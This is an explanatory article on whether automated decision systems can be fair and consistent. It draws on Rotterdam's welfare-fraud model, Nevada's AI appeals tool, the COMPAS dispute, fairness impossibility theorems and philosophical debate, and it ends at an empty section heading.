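# Whether AI programs can be designed to make fair decisions consistently in complex situations

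## What the question asks

An automated decision system is software that makes or recommends decisions about people. It may be a short scoring formula or a large artificial intelligence (AI) program. Employers use such systems to sort job applications, lenders to judge borrowers, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and public agencies to choose which benefit claims to check. Whether these systems can be designed to make fair decisions consistently in complex situations is a question for computer science, law and moral philosophy. Its wording comes from a survey in Pew Research Center's *How Americans think about artificial intelligence*. Nearly every term in the question has more than one meaning, so people who seem to disagree about the answer may be answering different questions.

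### How a program makes a decision

The Dutch city of Rotterdam used such a system from 2017 to 2021 to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. Journalists later obtained the model, its source code and the data behind it, so Braun, Constantaras and colleagues could follow the whole path from a person's file to an investigation (*Suspicion Machines Methodology*).

Rotterdam began with the files of people it had already investigated and labelled each one "fraud" or "no fraud". That label was the target, the measured outcome that builders train a system to predict. The files also held 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, gender, neighbourhood, command of Dutch and caseworkers' comments, some of them on physical appearance. A training program then looked for combinations of this information that separated the two labels, and produced 500 decision trees.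 A decision tree is a series of questions, such as whether the person is a woman, in which each answer leads to another question (up to nine in Rotterdam's case) and finally to a number. Each new tree corrects some of the earlier trees' error. Adding up a person's 500 numbers and rescaling the sum gives a risk score between 0 and 1, the system's estimate of how likely fraud is.

To turn a risk score into a decision, somebody has to choose a threshold, the score at or above which the system flags a person. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives the usual rule as d(x) = 1 if and only if s(x) ≥ t, where x is the recorded facts about a person, s(x) is the risk score, t is the threshold, and d(x) = 1 means that the agency acts. Rotterdam set its threshold by rank. Officials referred the highest-scoring 10 percent of benefit recipients for investigation, about 1,000 people on average.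 Investigators checked some people's bank statements and visited others at home, where they reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. People sometimes lost part or all of their benefits over small errors.

People made choices at each of these steps, and the choice of target is the easiest to overlook. About half of the training files carried the fraud label, but the city found some irregularity in only about 21 percent of recipients picked at random. The rates differ because many of the people in the files had come under investigation after anonymous tips or in sweeps aimed at one demographic group. Rotterdam wanted to find fraud, but its files recorded investigators' conclusions about people already chosen for investigation.

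*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, treats this gap between target and goal as a persistent weakness of prediction. A college that wants promising students may train a program to predict grade averages, and will then favour applicants who take easy classes. Police forces that want to predict crime have data on arrests instead. Other automated decisions don't rest on predictions. Programmers may translate an existing rule into code, as many agencies do with eligibility for benefits, or train a program to reproduce human judgments, as when software grades essays the way teachers graded earlier ones. These programs repeat any flaws in the rule or judgments they copy. Prediction at least gives a reason for using each criterion, which is that it helps to forecast the target.

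A large language model works differently again. It is a program trained on enormous quantities of text so that it can take in a request in ordinary prose and write a reply. In early 2026, Nevada's employment department was preparing to use one for appeals over unemployment benefits. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the tool checks the hearing record and documents against Nevada law and drafts a ruling, which a human referee must approve. TechRadar's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* reports that the department chose to build on Google's existing platform rather than train a new model. The tool therefore has no list of 315 variables, no target specific to unemployment appeals, and no formula for this task that a journalist could examine as the Rotterdam team did. It takes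 in the facts of a case in the words people used and writes out a judgment. Officials can still count its errors. When Nevada's staff ran old appeals through the tool, they found that it sometimes cited the wrong law or missed some of the documents. The director said the department had since fixed these faults.

### Counting the errors

Most arguments about fairness in these systems are about a few proportions, which are easy to confuse. Suppose a city has 100 welfare recipients, of whom 20 have broken the rules, and it investigates the ten with the highest scores. Ten people chosen at random would include two rule-breakers on average. According to Rotterdam's own evaluation, its model did 50 percent better than random selection, which in this example would mean finding three.

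| | Broke the rules | Kept the rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Not flagged | 17 | 73 | 90 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the target outcome, here 20 in 100. It depends on which outcome you count. In an example from *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017), the base rate is 0.65 for succeeding on parole and therefore 0.35 for failing. Two groups, such as men and women, may have different base rates for the same outcome.

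The false positive rate is the share of people wrongly flagged among those for whom the outcome is false. In the table, eighty people kept the rules and the system flagged seven of them, so the rate is 7/80, or just under 9 percent. The false negative rate is the share of people missed among those for whom the outcome is true, which is 17 of 20, or 85 percent. The chance that a flag is mistaken is a separate figure, seven in ten. Sources differ on which figure to call the "false positive rate". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* divides by everyone flagged, which gives 70 percent here, while Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* uses the standard definition, which divides by everyone who did nothing wrong and gives 9 percent.

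Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the city investigates 20 people instead of ten, it will probably catch more rule-breakers and will almost certainly investigate more innocent people. The data don't determine where to set the threshold. According to *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), the threshold reflects how bad the decision maker considers each kind of error to be, so the worse a false positive is, the higher the threshold should be.

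People usually compare groups defined by a protected attribute, a trait on which the law generally forbids discrimination. The Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) lists the protected attributes in US employment law as race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, age (40 and over), disability and genetic information. Rotterdam's model used age and gender directly, along with about 20 variables about language. The Netherlands Institute of Human Rights has found that selecting people as high-risk by language is indirect discrimination by origin. Language was therefore a proxy, a permitted input that carries information about a protected attribute.

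### What "fair" may mean

One of the Rotterdam experiments shows how far two ordinary senses of "fair" can diverge. In the city's records, parents were flagged almost 1.7 times as often as expected from their share of the data. Braun and colleagues then scored copies of the records in which they had changed only the entry for children, making everybody a parent in one copy and nobody a parent in another. In this test, people with one child were over-represented among those flagged by a factor of only 1.09. Most of the original difference came from other facts that tend to accompany parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. Someone who judges fairness by outcomes between groups will look at the 1.7, while someone who asks whether a particular person fared worse for having a child will look at the 1.09.

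Neither number proves unfairness by itself. The journalists did not have the fraud labels, so they could not check whether parents broke the rules more often. Binns (2019) argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that the supposed conflict between the two senses of fairness rests on a misconception. But the two senses still need different tests, and a system can do well on one and badly on the other.

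Both senses compare one person or group with another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes complaints in which a person objects to being treated less well than she ought to be, regardless of how others are treated. She may have had no chance to be heard, or no explanation she could understand. Human rights groups raised this kind of objection to predictive systems like Rotterdam's, under which people can be investigated without having done anything suspicious and then have no way to get a meaningful explanation. Equal flagging rates for every group would not answer that objection, because it concerns procedure.

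A more radical doubt is whether "fair" is the right word for a program at all. Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that the debate over making algorithms fair is misdirected, because their statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. On this view, one must judge the organisation that uses the system and the politics around it. Rotterdam gives this view some support, because the same score could lead to a look at a bank statement or a search of someone's laundry, and the model played no part in that choice.

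### What "consistently" may mean

Consistency across people means that two applicants who are alike in every relevant respect get the same decision. Human institutions can fail at this even when each official decides consistently, because different officials may judge similar cases differently. Software that applies one fixed rule to everyone removes that source of variation, which is a large part of its appeal.

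Consistency across repetitions means that a system decides the same case the same way each time. Rotterdam's decision trees will always give the same file the same score, but language models are not guaranteed to do so. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026) reports tests of seven models, four of them of a new type that returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. Changing a table's format or the order of its rows and columns changed many decisions, for both the new and the older type of language model.

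Even a fixed formula may change over time. Rotterdam retrained its model every year on new data, and only 70 percent of the variables in the 2017–2018 version were still there in 2020–2021. A recipient whose life had not changed could have been safe one year and under suspicion the next. This matters because people plan around the rules they expect to face. It also makes a claim of consistency hard to assess without supporting figures. *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award entry from the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation, reports that consistency across cases has "significantly improved" but gives no figure.

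A rule can be applied consistently and still be unfair. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives the example of a coach who always picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers, which is no good reason to choose or reject anyone. A more realistic example in the chapter is a health system's program for choosing patients who would benefit from extra care. Its developers trained it to predict the cost of care, as a stand-in for need. Less had been spent on Black patients than on other patients who were equally ill, so the program consistently underestimated how much Black patients would benefit.

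A program can also do well on measures of group fairness while treating individuals inconsistently. For example, a program could flag ten people by lot from each of two groups of 100 with the same base rate. Both groups would have the same flagging rate on every run and the same error rates over many runs, but who gets flagged would change from run to run. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) describes something close to this in trained models. The method it studied performed reasonably well on measures of fairness and accuracy, but arbitrariness in the decisions was so widespread that, according to the paper, those measures arguably deserve little weight in practice.

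### What "complex" may mean

A situation may be complex simply because many facts are relevant to it. Computers handle this kind of complexity well. A program can easily process 315 variables, which a caseworker would struggle to do.

Fair decisions are harder to design for when aims conflict. A college may want strong scholars, good athletes and the students with the greatest need, and doing better on one aim often means doing worse on another. Admissions officers can weigh these aims loosely, case by case, but the designers of a system that predicts a target must first combine them into a single number. They can't learn from more data how much athletic promise should count relative to need.

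Other cases are difficult because nobody foresaw them. An assessor once filled in an electronic form to determine whether a sick person qualified for a state-provided caregiver. One field was for foot problems, and the assessor entered that there were none because the person was an amputee. Only a few facts mattered in this case, and any human reader would have understood them at once. But the designers had decided in advance which facts could count, and the form had no place to record the amputation.

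### What "can be designed" may ask for

Strictly, making fair decisions consistently means being fair every time, so one clear failure is enough for a "no". Rotterdam's officials in effect gave that answer for their own model when they accepted that it could never be 100 percent free from bias. They changed its selection of variables four times before suspending it in 2021.

Engineers and contract lawyers seldom use the phrase so strictly, and ask instead for an acceptable standard. Nevada's contract with Google required a 90 percent success rate, meaning that state workers would judge nine in ten rulings correct. People can check whether a tool meets such a standard. But somebody has to decide that one wrong draft in ten is tolerable, given that a referee may not catch it, and the figure doesn't show whose cases go wrong. The tool could still pass if every error fell on claimants who speak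 little English.

The phrase may also mean only an improvement on present practice. This was one of the aims of Amsterdam's officials when they set out to build a welfare model that would outperform human caseworkers. By that standard, a system with a known bias can count as a success if the people who made the decisions before were worse. Establishing that requires measuring their performance too.

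## Equal treatment of groups and why its measures conflict

Researchers have proposed many ways to measure whether a program treats groups equally. Most of the debate is about four of them, and each corresponds to a complaint an affected person might make.

### Four measures and the complaints behind them

Demographic parity requires a program to select (or flag) each group at the same rate. A program that sorts job applications fails this test if it picks a smaller share of women than men for interviews. American employment law has a looser test, the four-fifths rule, which *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes. Under this rule, selecting a protected group at less than 80 percent of the rate for the most favoured group counts as evidence of adverse impact. An employer that interviews 50 percent of male applicants would therefore need to interview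 at least 40 percent of female applicants. Either test can be checked without knowing who would have done the job well. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give that as the reason many legal and professional frameworks have adopted demographic parity.

Equal error rates means that a program has the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in each group. A defendant who stays out of trouble after her release can object under this standard if the court's program labelled her dangerous and makes that mistake more often with people of her race. The standard compares people with the same outcome, so those who did not reoffend are compared only with others who did not. Applying it requires data on what people went on to do.

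A risk score is calibrated if each value of the score corresponds to the same probability of the outcome in every group. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS, a risk score Northpointe developed for American courts, was not calibrated between men and women. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, 61.2 percent of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, but only 47.5 percent of women with the same rating did. Judges who assume that "high risk" means the same thing for everyone will be too hard on women. Knowing about the difference gives them a reason to treat men and women with the same rating differently. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, count this incentive as an argument for calibration.

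Predictive parity, the corresponding standard for flags, requires that the share of flagged people for whom the outcome is true be the same in every group. Otherwise, a flag is weaker evidence against members of one group than against members of another, even though both face the same treatment. Calibration does not guarantee predictive parity. Suppose a program uses a calibrated score and flags people above 50 percent. If most flagged people in one group score around 90 percent and most in another score around 60 percent, about nine in ten flags will be right in the first group and about six in ten in the second.

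### The dispute over COMPAS

Defendants in Broward County, Florida, answer a COMPAS questionnaire when they are booked into jail, and the software gives each a score from 1 to 10. Courts there use it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica obtained the scores from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request and matched them by name and date of birth to later criminal records. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and treated every score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as a flag. Its published counts give these figures:

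| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

In 2016, ProPublica charged that COMPAS was biased, citing its error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to have a medium or high score as white defendants who did not reoffend, while COMPAS more often gave low scores to white defendants who did reoffend. Northpointe responded by citing predictive parity, the last row of the table. A flag was about equally reliable for both races, and by ProPublica's own count it was slightly more reliable for Black defendants. Flores and colleagues, who also disputed ProPublica's charge, checked calibration by race and found that COMPAS satisfied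 it.

Both sides had their statistics right. Some critics thought ProPublica had set the threshold too low, but Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, also found a large gap in error rates at a higher threshold. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a more serious fault in how ProPublica assembled its data, which had raised the overall reoffending rate from the correct 36.2 percent to 45.1 percent. This hardly affected the error rates, but it did affect the share of flagged people who reoffended, so the 63 and 59 percent in the table are less reliable than the error rates ProPublica relied on.

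Northpointe's defence covered only race. The rates for people rated high risk show that COMPAS did not meet Northpointe's own standard when men are compared with women. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### Why a flag cannot satisfy both sides

Chouldechova showed that no program could meet both sides' demands in Broward County. The proof works by counting. In a group of N people with base rate p, the outcome is true for pN people. If the program's false negative rate is FNR, it correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them.

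Let PPV, short for positive predictive value, be the share of flagged people for whom the outcome is true. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones. If PPV is 70 percent, for example, there are three mistaken flags for every seven correct ones. The number of people wrongly flagged is therefore pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. The false positive rate, FPR, is this number divided by the (1 − p)N people for whom the outcome is false. N cancels out, which leaves

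FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

Predictive parity means that PPV is the same in both groups. If the false negative rates are also the same, p/(1 − p) is the only term that can differ, and it differs whenever the base rates do. The false positive rates must then also differ, unless the program makes no false positives or correctly flags nobody.

In a hypothetical example, a program checks two groups of 1,000 people for an outcome that 50 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B have. In both groups, 70 percent of the people it flags have the outcome, and it misses 30 percent of all the people who have it.

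| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome true | 500 | 200 |
| Missed | 150 | 60 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 140 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 60 |
| Outcome false | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 150/500 = 30% | 60/800 = 7.5% |

People in group A for whom the outcome is false are four times as likely to be flagged as such people in group B. The whole difference comes from the factor p/(1 − p), which is 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B. The gap would appear even if the data were perfect and the program had no information about group membership.

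A designer can close the gap in false positive rates only by worsening another measure. She could keep 70 percent of flags correct in both groups and lower group A's false positive rate to 7.5 percent. By the identity, the program would then catch only 17.5 percent of the true cases in group A, against 70 percent in group B. Or she could let group B's false positive rate rise to 30 percent. The program would then flag 140 people in group B correctly and 240 wrongly, so only 37 percent of its flags in that group would be correct.

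Moving a single threshold for everyone doesn't equalize error rates between groups. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) plots these rates for a calibrated score in groups with base rates of 50 and 30 percent, and a gap remains at every threshold.

ProPublica's follow-up article, *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, reported that the bias the newsroom had found "arises inevitably from the test's design". That claim is stronger than the identity supports. Chouldechova concluded that some imbalance in the error rates must exist, and the identity can be used to work out how much of the imbalance in COMPAS came from the base rates. In ProPublica's data, p/(1 − p) is about 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. With equal predictive values and equal false negative rates, the false positive rate for Black defendants would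 have been 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. It was actually 1.9 times as high. The remainder arose because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders. Its slightly higher predictive value for Black defendants only partly offset this effect.

Chouldechova also calculated how such a gap can affect penalties. If a court gives everyone rated high risk the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum, the average penalties for people in two groups who do not reoffend will differ by the gap in false positive rates times the difference between the two penalties. With ProPublica's rates and a one-year difference between the penalties, Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve an average of about two and a half months more than white defendants who did not. The effect depends on how the rating is used. Some agencies use high scores to offer people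 help in staying out of trouble, so a high rating may benefit them.

### Scores, and the two exceptions

Many programs report a score and let someone else set the threshold. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that the conflict also applies to scores. They proved that a score can meet three conditions at once only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The first condition is calibration within each group. The second is that people for whom the outcome is true have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people for whom it is false do too. The last two conditions adapt equal error rates to scores.

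A little algebra shows why. Let a be the average score of people for whom the outcome is true, and b the average score of everyone else. If the score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p, so p = p × a + (1 − p) × b. Rearranging gives b = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − a), where p/(1 − p) is the same factor as in Chouldechova's identity. If a is 0.7, then b must be 0.3 in a group with a base rate of 50 percent and 0.075 in a group with a base rate of 20 percent. But a and b are each supposed to be the same in both groups, and with different base rates that is possible only if a is 1 and b is 0, which is perfect prediction.

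Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can almost meet the three conditions only if it predicts almost perfectly or the groups have almost equal base rates. The theorem applies to risk scores however they are produced, including by a panel of human judges, so replacing the program with people would not remove the conflict.

If base rates really are equal across groups, all three conditions can be met. The simplest way is to give everybody the base rate as a score, which is useless for telling people apart, but more informative solutions may exist. Making base rates equal in the data can still leave a disparity between groups. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* describes a 2026 study in which Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data until the groups' base rates matched. The result looked like parity on the usual measures, but a disparity of about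 10 percent remained when measured with data from an audit study.

Perfect prediction is impossible for most decisions about people, because two people with identical files can go on to do different things. Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, shows that this uncertainty creates a problem even when fairness is judged by a single measure. Suppose the best possible rule would be wrong about 20 percent of one group and 5 percent of another. Equalising the error rates would mean being wrong about at least 20 percent of each group. Than also argues that learning from limited data creates disparities even where a perfect rule exists, but the evidence for this is weaker. The theorem shows that, in the worst case, the expected ratio between the two groups' error rates is at least 1/4. Equal error rates would give a ratio of 1, so this bound alone does not rule them out.

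### Demographic parity against the rest

The COMPAS dispute did not involve demographic parity, which Chouldechova thought hard to justify for predicting crime. Demographic parity also conflicts with the other measures. A group with base rate p has a selection rate of p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR. If two groups have the same error rates, their selection rates differ by the gap in base rates multiplied by (1 − FNR − FPR). This difference is zero only if the base rates are equal or if the program selects people with and without the outcome at the same rate.

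Bargh and colleagues give an example of the second possibility. A bank preselects mortgage applications from 6,000 experienced workers, a third of whom would repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, a tenth of whom would. Its program selects 30 percent of each group, including 30 percent of those who would repay and 30 percent of those who would not. This satisfies both demographic parity and equal error rates, but the program identifies applicants who would repay no better than random selection would.

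Demographic parity conflicts with calibration because a calibrated score averages to the base rate in each group, so groups with different base rates cannot have the same distribution of scores. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) combines these results, showing that if base rates differ, no informative but imperfect score can satisfy any two of demographic parity (at every threshold), equal error rates and calibration.

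The paper also measures the size of the trade-off, which can be modest. In ProPublica's data the base rates differ by 12 percentage points, and COMPAS flagged reoffenders about 30 points more often than it flagged other people. A program that separated the two groups as well as COMPAS did, but with the same error rates for both races, would flag Black defendants just under four points more often than white defendants, compared with the actual difference of 24 points. Equalizing error rates in Broward County could therefore have come fairly close to achieving demographic parity as well, but the same flag or score would have meant a very different likelihood of reoffending for each race.

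### How much unfairness has to remain

An impossibility theorem tells a designer that she cannot eliminate every kind of unfairness, but not how much she has to accept. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, calculate the amount for any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole. They add up three gaps between groups A and B: in what a given score means, in the average score of people for whom the outcome is true, and in the average score of everyone else. Each gap counts for more where there are many people and both groups are well represented. The sum always equals

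MSE × [share of group A among true cases − share of group A among all others].

The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between a person's score and the outcome, which is 1 if true and 0 if false. Elzayn and Goldin call the whole product the "total unfairness budget".

In the example with 1,000 people in each group, group A has 500 of the 700 true cases (71 percent) and 500 of the 1,300 others (38 percent). A flag can count as a score of 0.70 for flagged people and 0.16 for everyone else, because those are the shares of true cases among them. The mean squared error is then about 0.16 and the budget about 0.053. The gap in false positive rates accounts for roughly a third of the budget, and the rest comes from a gap among people the program did not flag. The outcome is true for 30 percent of them in group A but only 7.5 percent in group B, so being cleared is much less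 reliable in group A.

For yes-or-no outcomes, a more accurate score therefore leaves less total unfairness to divide among these three gaps. This contradicts the common view that a designer must give up accuracy to make a system fairer. When Elzayn and Goldin trained models on the COMPAS data with increasing amounts of information about each person, total unfairness fell as accuracy rose. When they applied standard methods for correcting unfairness, the methods that reduced one gap tended to widen another, and total unfairness grew because the models had become less accurate.

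Because the total is a net figure, a gap that favours group A can cancel one that favours group B. The total may be small even when there are two large injustices, and it should not be read as a measure of harm. The calculation also covers only one protected attribute with two values.

The conflict can disappear when the outcome is an amount. Elzayn and Goldin construct such a case, illustrated here with the share of a loan that a borrower repays. Every share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. The lender can tell in advance only whether someone will repay more than half, and predicts 75 percent for those who will and 25 percent for the rest. One group makes up 90 percent of the people who repay more than half and 10 percent of the rest, but within each of these categories, the repaid shares are distributed the same way for both groups. The predictions are then calibrated for both groups,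 and any two people who repay the same share get the same prediction regardless of group, even though the groups differ greatly and the predictions are imprecise.

Few real lenders will be in this position. The case depends on knowing for certain which half a borrower falls in, and the prediction jumps from 25 to 75 percent between a person who repays 49 percent and one who repays 51. Elzayn and Goldin prove that the impossibility returns if predictions never vary more sharply than the outcomes themselves and one group's share of the population steadily rises (or falls) as the outcome increases. When outcomes are measured as amounts, the unfairness budget is also no longer firmly tied to accuracy, so a more precise model may have a larger one.

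### Two ways around the theorems

Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, found a way to have both calibration and equal error rates for a yes-or-no outcome. The impossibility theorems apply when a single output has to meet both standards. Reich and Vijaykumar instead require calibration in the scores and equal error rates in the decisions that result from applying one threshold to those scores.

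Suppose the program in the example has false positive and false negative rates of 30 percent in both groups. In group A, the outcome is then true for 70 percent of flagged people and 30 percent of the others. In group B, the figures are 37 and 10 percent. If the program reports these percentages as scores, the scores are calibrated. A decision maker who acts on any score above one third will act on exactly the people the program flagged, so the decisions have equal error rates in both groups.

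This solution increases the number of people wrongly flagged in group B from 60 to 240, makes nobody in group A better off, and breaks predictive parity. It also works only for thresholds between 30 and 37 percent. At a threshold of 50 percent, a decision maker would act on nobody in group B. Reich and Vijaykumar's method searches for the solution that loses the least accuracy at a given threshold, but sometimes no solution exists. Better information about people makes a solution more likely to exist and reduces the loss of accuracy. The method also has to assign some scores partly at random, so two people with identical files may receive different scores.

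The method removed the racial gap in error rates when applied to the COMPAS scores with a threshold of 54 percent, and it kept the scores calibrated. Reich and Vijaykumar also tested it on simulated lending, using a large American household survey to predict who would be able to pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills. They set the method to equalise only the chance that a creditworthy applicant gets a loan.

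| Method | Creditworthy applicants approved: more educated | Creditworthy applicants approved: less educated | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate score | 79.5% | 66.1% | 0.517 |
| Reich and Vijaykumar's method | 72.7% | 72.7% | 0.532 |
| Sensitive information left out | 60.3% | 51.8% | 0.591 |

Equality came partly from making creditworthy people with more education worse off, and it cost the lender about 3 percent in extra losses. Leaving out sensitive information, a common practice, was worse for the lender and for creditworthy applicants in both groups.

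Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, note that base rates can change, because people may pay their taxes or follow a regulation partly because of how an agency will treat them. In the model, each person compares the cost of complying with the expected reward, which is the value of a favourable decision multiplied by how much compliance improves the chance of getting one. An agency can equalise the two groups' error rates and then adjust the value of a favourable decision for each group until both comply at the same rate. The groups then have equal base rates, so predictive parity holds as well.

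The drawback is that the same decision may then have different consequences for different groups. In one of Penn and Patty's examples, the cost of complying follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for one group and on 1 for the other. If complying raises the chance of a favourable decision by 50 percentage points, and a favourable decision is worth 1 to everybody, 69 percent of the first group will comply and 31 percent of the second. To bring the second group up to 69 percent, the agency has to make a favourable decision worth 3 to that group, through larger rewards or heavier penalties. Governments already do something similar when they scale fines to income, but a fine that depended on race would be much harder to defend.

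An agency can treat everyone alike and still satisfy both measures if the same reward would bring both groups to the same rate of compliance. Penn and Patty limit the model to behaviour that people can still change, which excludes medical diagnoses and past crimes.

### Longer lists of criteria

Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite checklist can certify fairness, even if the groups have equal base rates and the program passes every item, so a regulator cannot solve the problem by writing a longer one. Many criteria compare the average of some quantity in two groups. Two groups may have the same average income, for instance, while one contains many more very rich and very poor people. Comparing the spread of incomes would reveal that difference, but two groups could have the same average and spread and still differ in some other way. Unless the groups' data are identical, some further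 comparison will always show a difference.

"Fairness" here is a very strict standard, because it requires that no difference at all remain between the groups' data, and many differences do nobody an injustice. The gap may also be small in practice. When Matsui Smola and Smola used the best possible criteria for the COMPAS data, the difference remaining after two of them was too small to measure. The theorem is a good reason to distrust a certificate showing only a pass, but a short list of criteria chosen for a particular decision can still detect most of what matters.

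The choice then depends on how the decision affects people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, since the main danger is missing someone. For detention, it recommends equal false positive rates, because each false positive means detaining someone who would not have offended. For a clinical score that a doctor reads against a single threshold, it recommends calibration. By that reasoning, ProPublica chose the right measure for COMPAS, which Broward County used to decide whom to hold before trial. But a judge also reads the score as an estimate of risk, much as the doctor does, and needs it to mean the same thing for every defendant.

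## Whether a statistical measure can define fairness

Many people have read the impossibility theorems as proof that no system can be fair. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. A fair system must satisfy several measures at once, including calibration and equal error rates.
2. No system can do so if the groups have different base rates and its predictions are imperfect.
3. Groups almost always have different base rates, and predictions about people are almost always imperfect.
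4. Therefore, almost no system can be fair.

The theorems establish the second step, and experience supports the third. The first step is a moral claim that no theorem supports. It also requires exact equality, and Matsui Smola and Smola point out that an approximately fair system can still make useful predictions. But the gaps in the COMPAS figures were large, so it still matters whether fairness requires closing them.

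### Coins in two rooms

We can test whether fairness requires a statistical measure by looking for a plainly fair system that violates it. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, describes such a system using weighted coins. Each person receives a coin at random and goes to room A or room B at random. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. To predict whose coin will land heads, the predictor reports the number on the label as the risk score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Nobody could predict better, and the predictor ignores which room a person is in.

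Suppose that in room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and eight have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, ten people have coins labelled 0.6 and ten have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, the results are:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coin lands heads (base rate) | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
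| False negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Landed heads, among those predicted heads | 75% | 60% |
| Average score, coin lands heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score, coin lands tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The predictor violates ten of the eleven measures Hedden lists from the literature, including demographic parity, equal error rates and predictive parity. It satisfies only calibration, because a label of 0.75 would mean a 75 percent chance of heads in either room. Half the coins in each room land heads, so the gaps between the rooms can't come from different base rates. They arise because room A's coins are strongly weighted, which makes them easy to predict, while room B's are close to even. Error rates partly reflect how predictable a group's members are, so a predictor that treats everyone alike will make more mistakes about the less predictable group.

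Hedden concludes that none of the ten measures is necessary for fairness. The argument also applies to cases that don't involve coins. If borrowers are randomly assigned to two rooms, any calibrated system that predicts loan defaults may violate the same ten measures, depending on which borrowers are in each room, without treating anybody worse for being in a particular room.

Hedden rejects a possible objection that the coin case is fair only because the predictions affect no one. If people were paid according to the predictions about them, he argues, the predictor would still not be treating anyone differently because of their room. He also doubts that predictions are harmless until somebody acts on them. For example, assuming from statistics that a Black man at a club is a waiter may wrong him even if nobody asks him for a drink.

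### Whether people are like coins

Hedden grants that race and gender differ from the rooms in the example, because they have been grounds for oppression and affect both how people behave and what their files contain. But one counterexample, however artificial, is enough to refute a claim about what fairness always requires. This leaves room for a narrower claim, such as that fairness requires equal error rates in the kinds of system people actually build.

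Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) argue in *People are not coins* that a statistical measure could define fairness. A label giving a coin's chance of landing heads describes that coin alone, and anyone could check it by tossing the coin a thousand times. A court can't release a defendant a thousand times, so COMPAS has to estimate her risk of reoffending from what other defendants did. They compare two car insurers. One sets a customer's premium from his own driving record. The other uses the accidents of people of his age and gender, so he pays for how other people drive.

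On this view, people have a claim to be treated as individuals, and predictions based on other people's records infringe it. Other considerations can outweigh the claim. For example, an emergency doctor may rely on statistics about a patient's race if this makes the patient more likely to survive. But an infringement needs a justification, and a large total benefit may not be enough. The harm done by mistakes may also have to be proportionate across groups, which equal error rates could achieve.

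In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher responds by modifying the coin example. Suppose a factory makes coins in batches, every coin in a batch has the same weighting, and the factory labels new coins by how earlier ones from the batch landed. Suppose also that the predictions help distribute a scarce good that society has decided to allocate by lottery. The labels now depend on data about other people's coins, and the stakes are real, yet the predictor still seems fair.

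Viganò and colleagues could reply that coins, unlike people, have no claim to individual treatment. But it is hard to see how equal error rates would satisfy that claim. A lender whose error rates are the same for men and women may still judge each applicant by other borrowers' records. Viganò and colleagues show that Hedden's case doesn't rule out a statistical requirement of fairness for systems like COMPAS, but they don't establish that there is one or say which measure it would involve.

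### Comparing error rates

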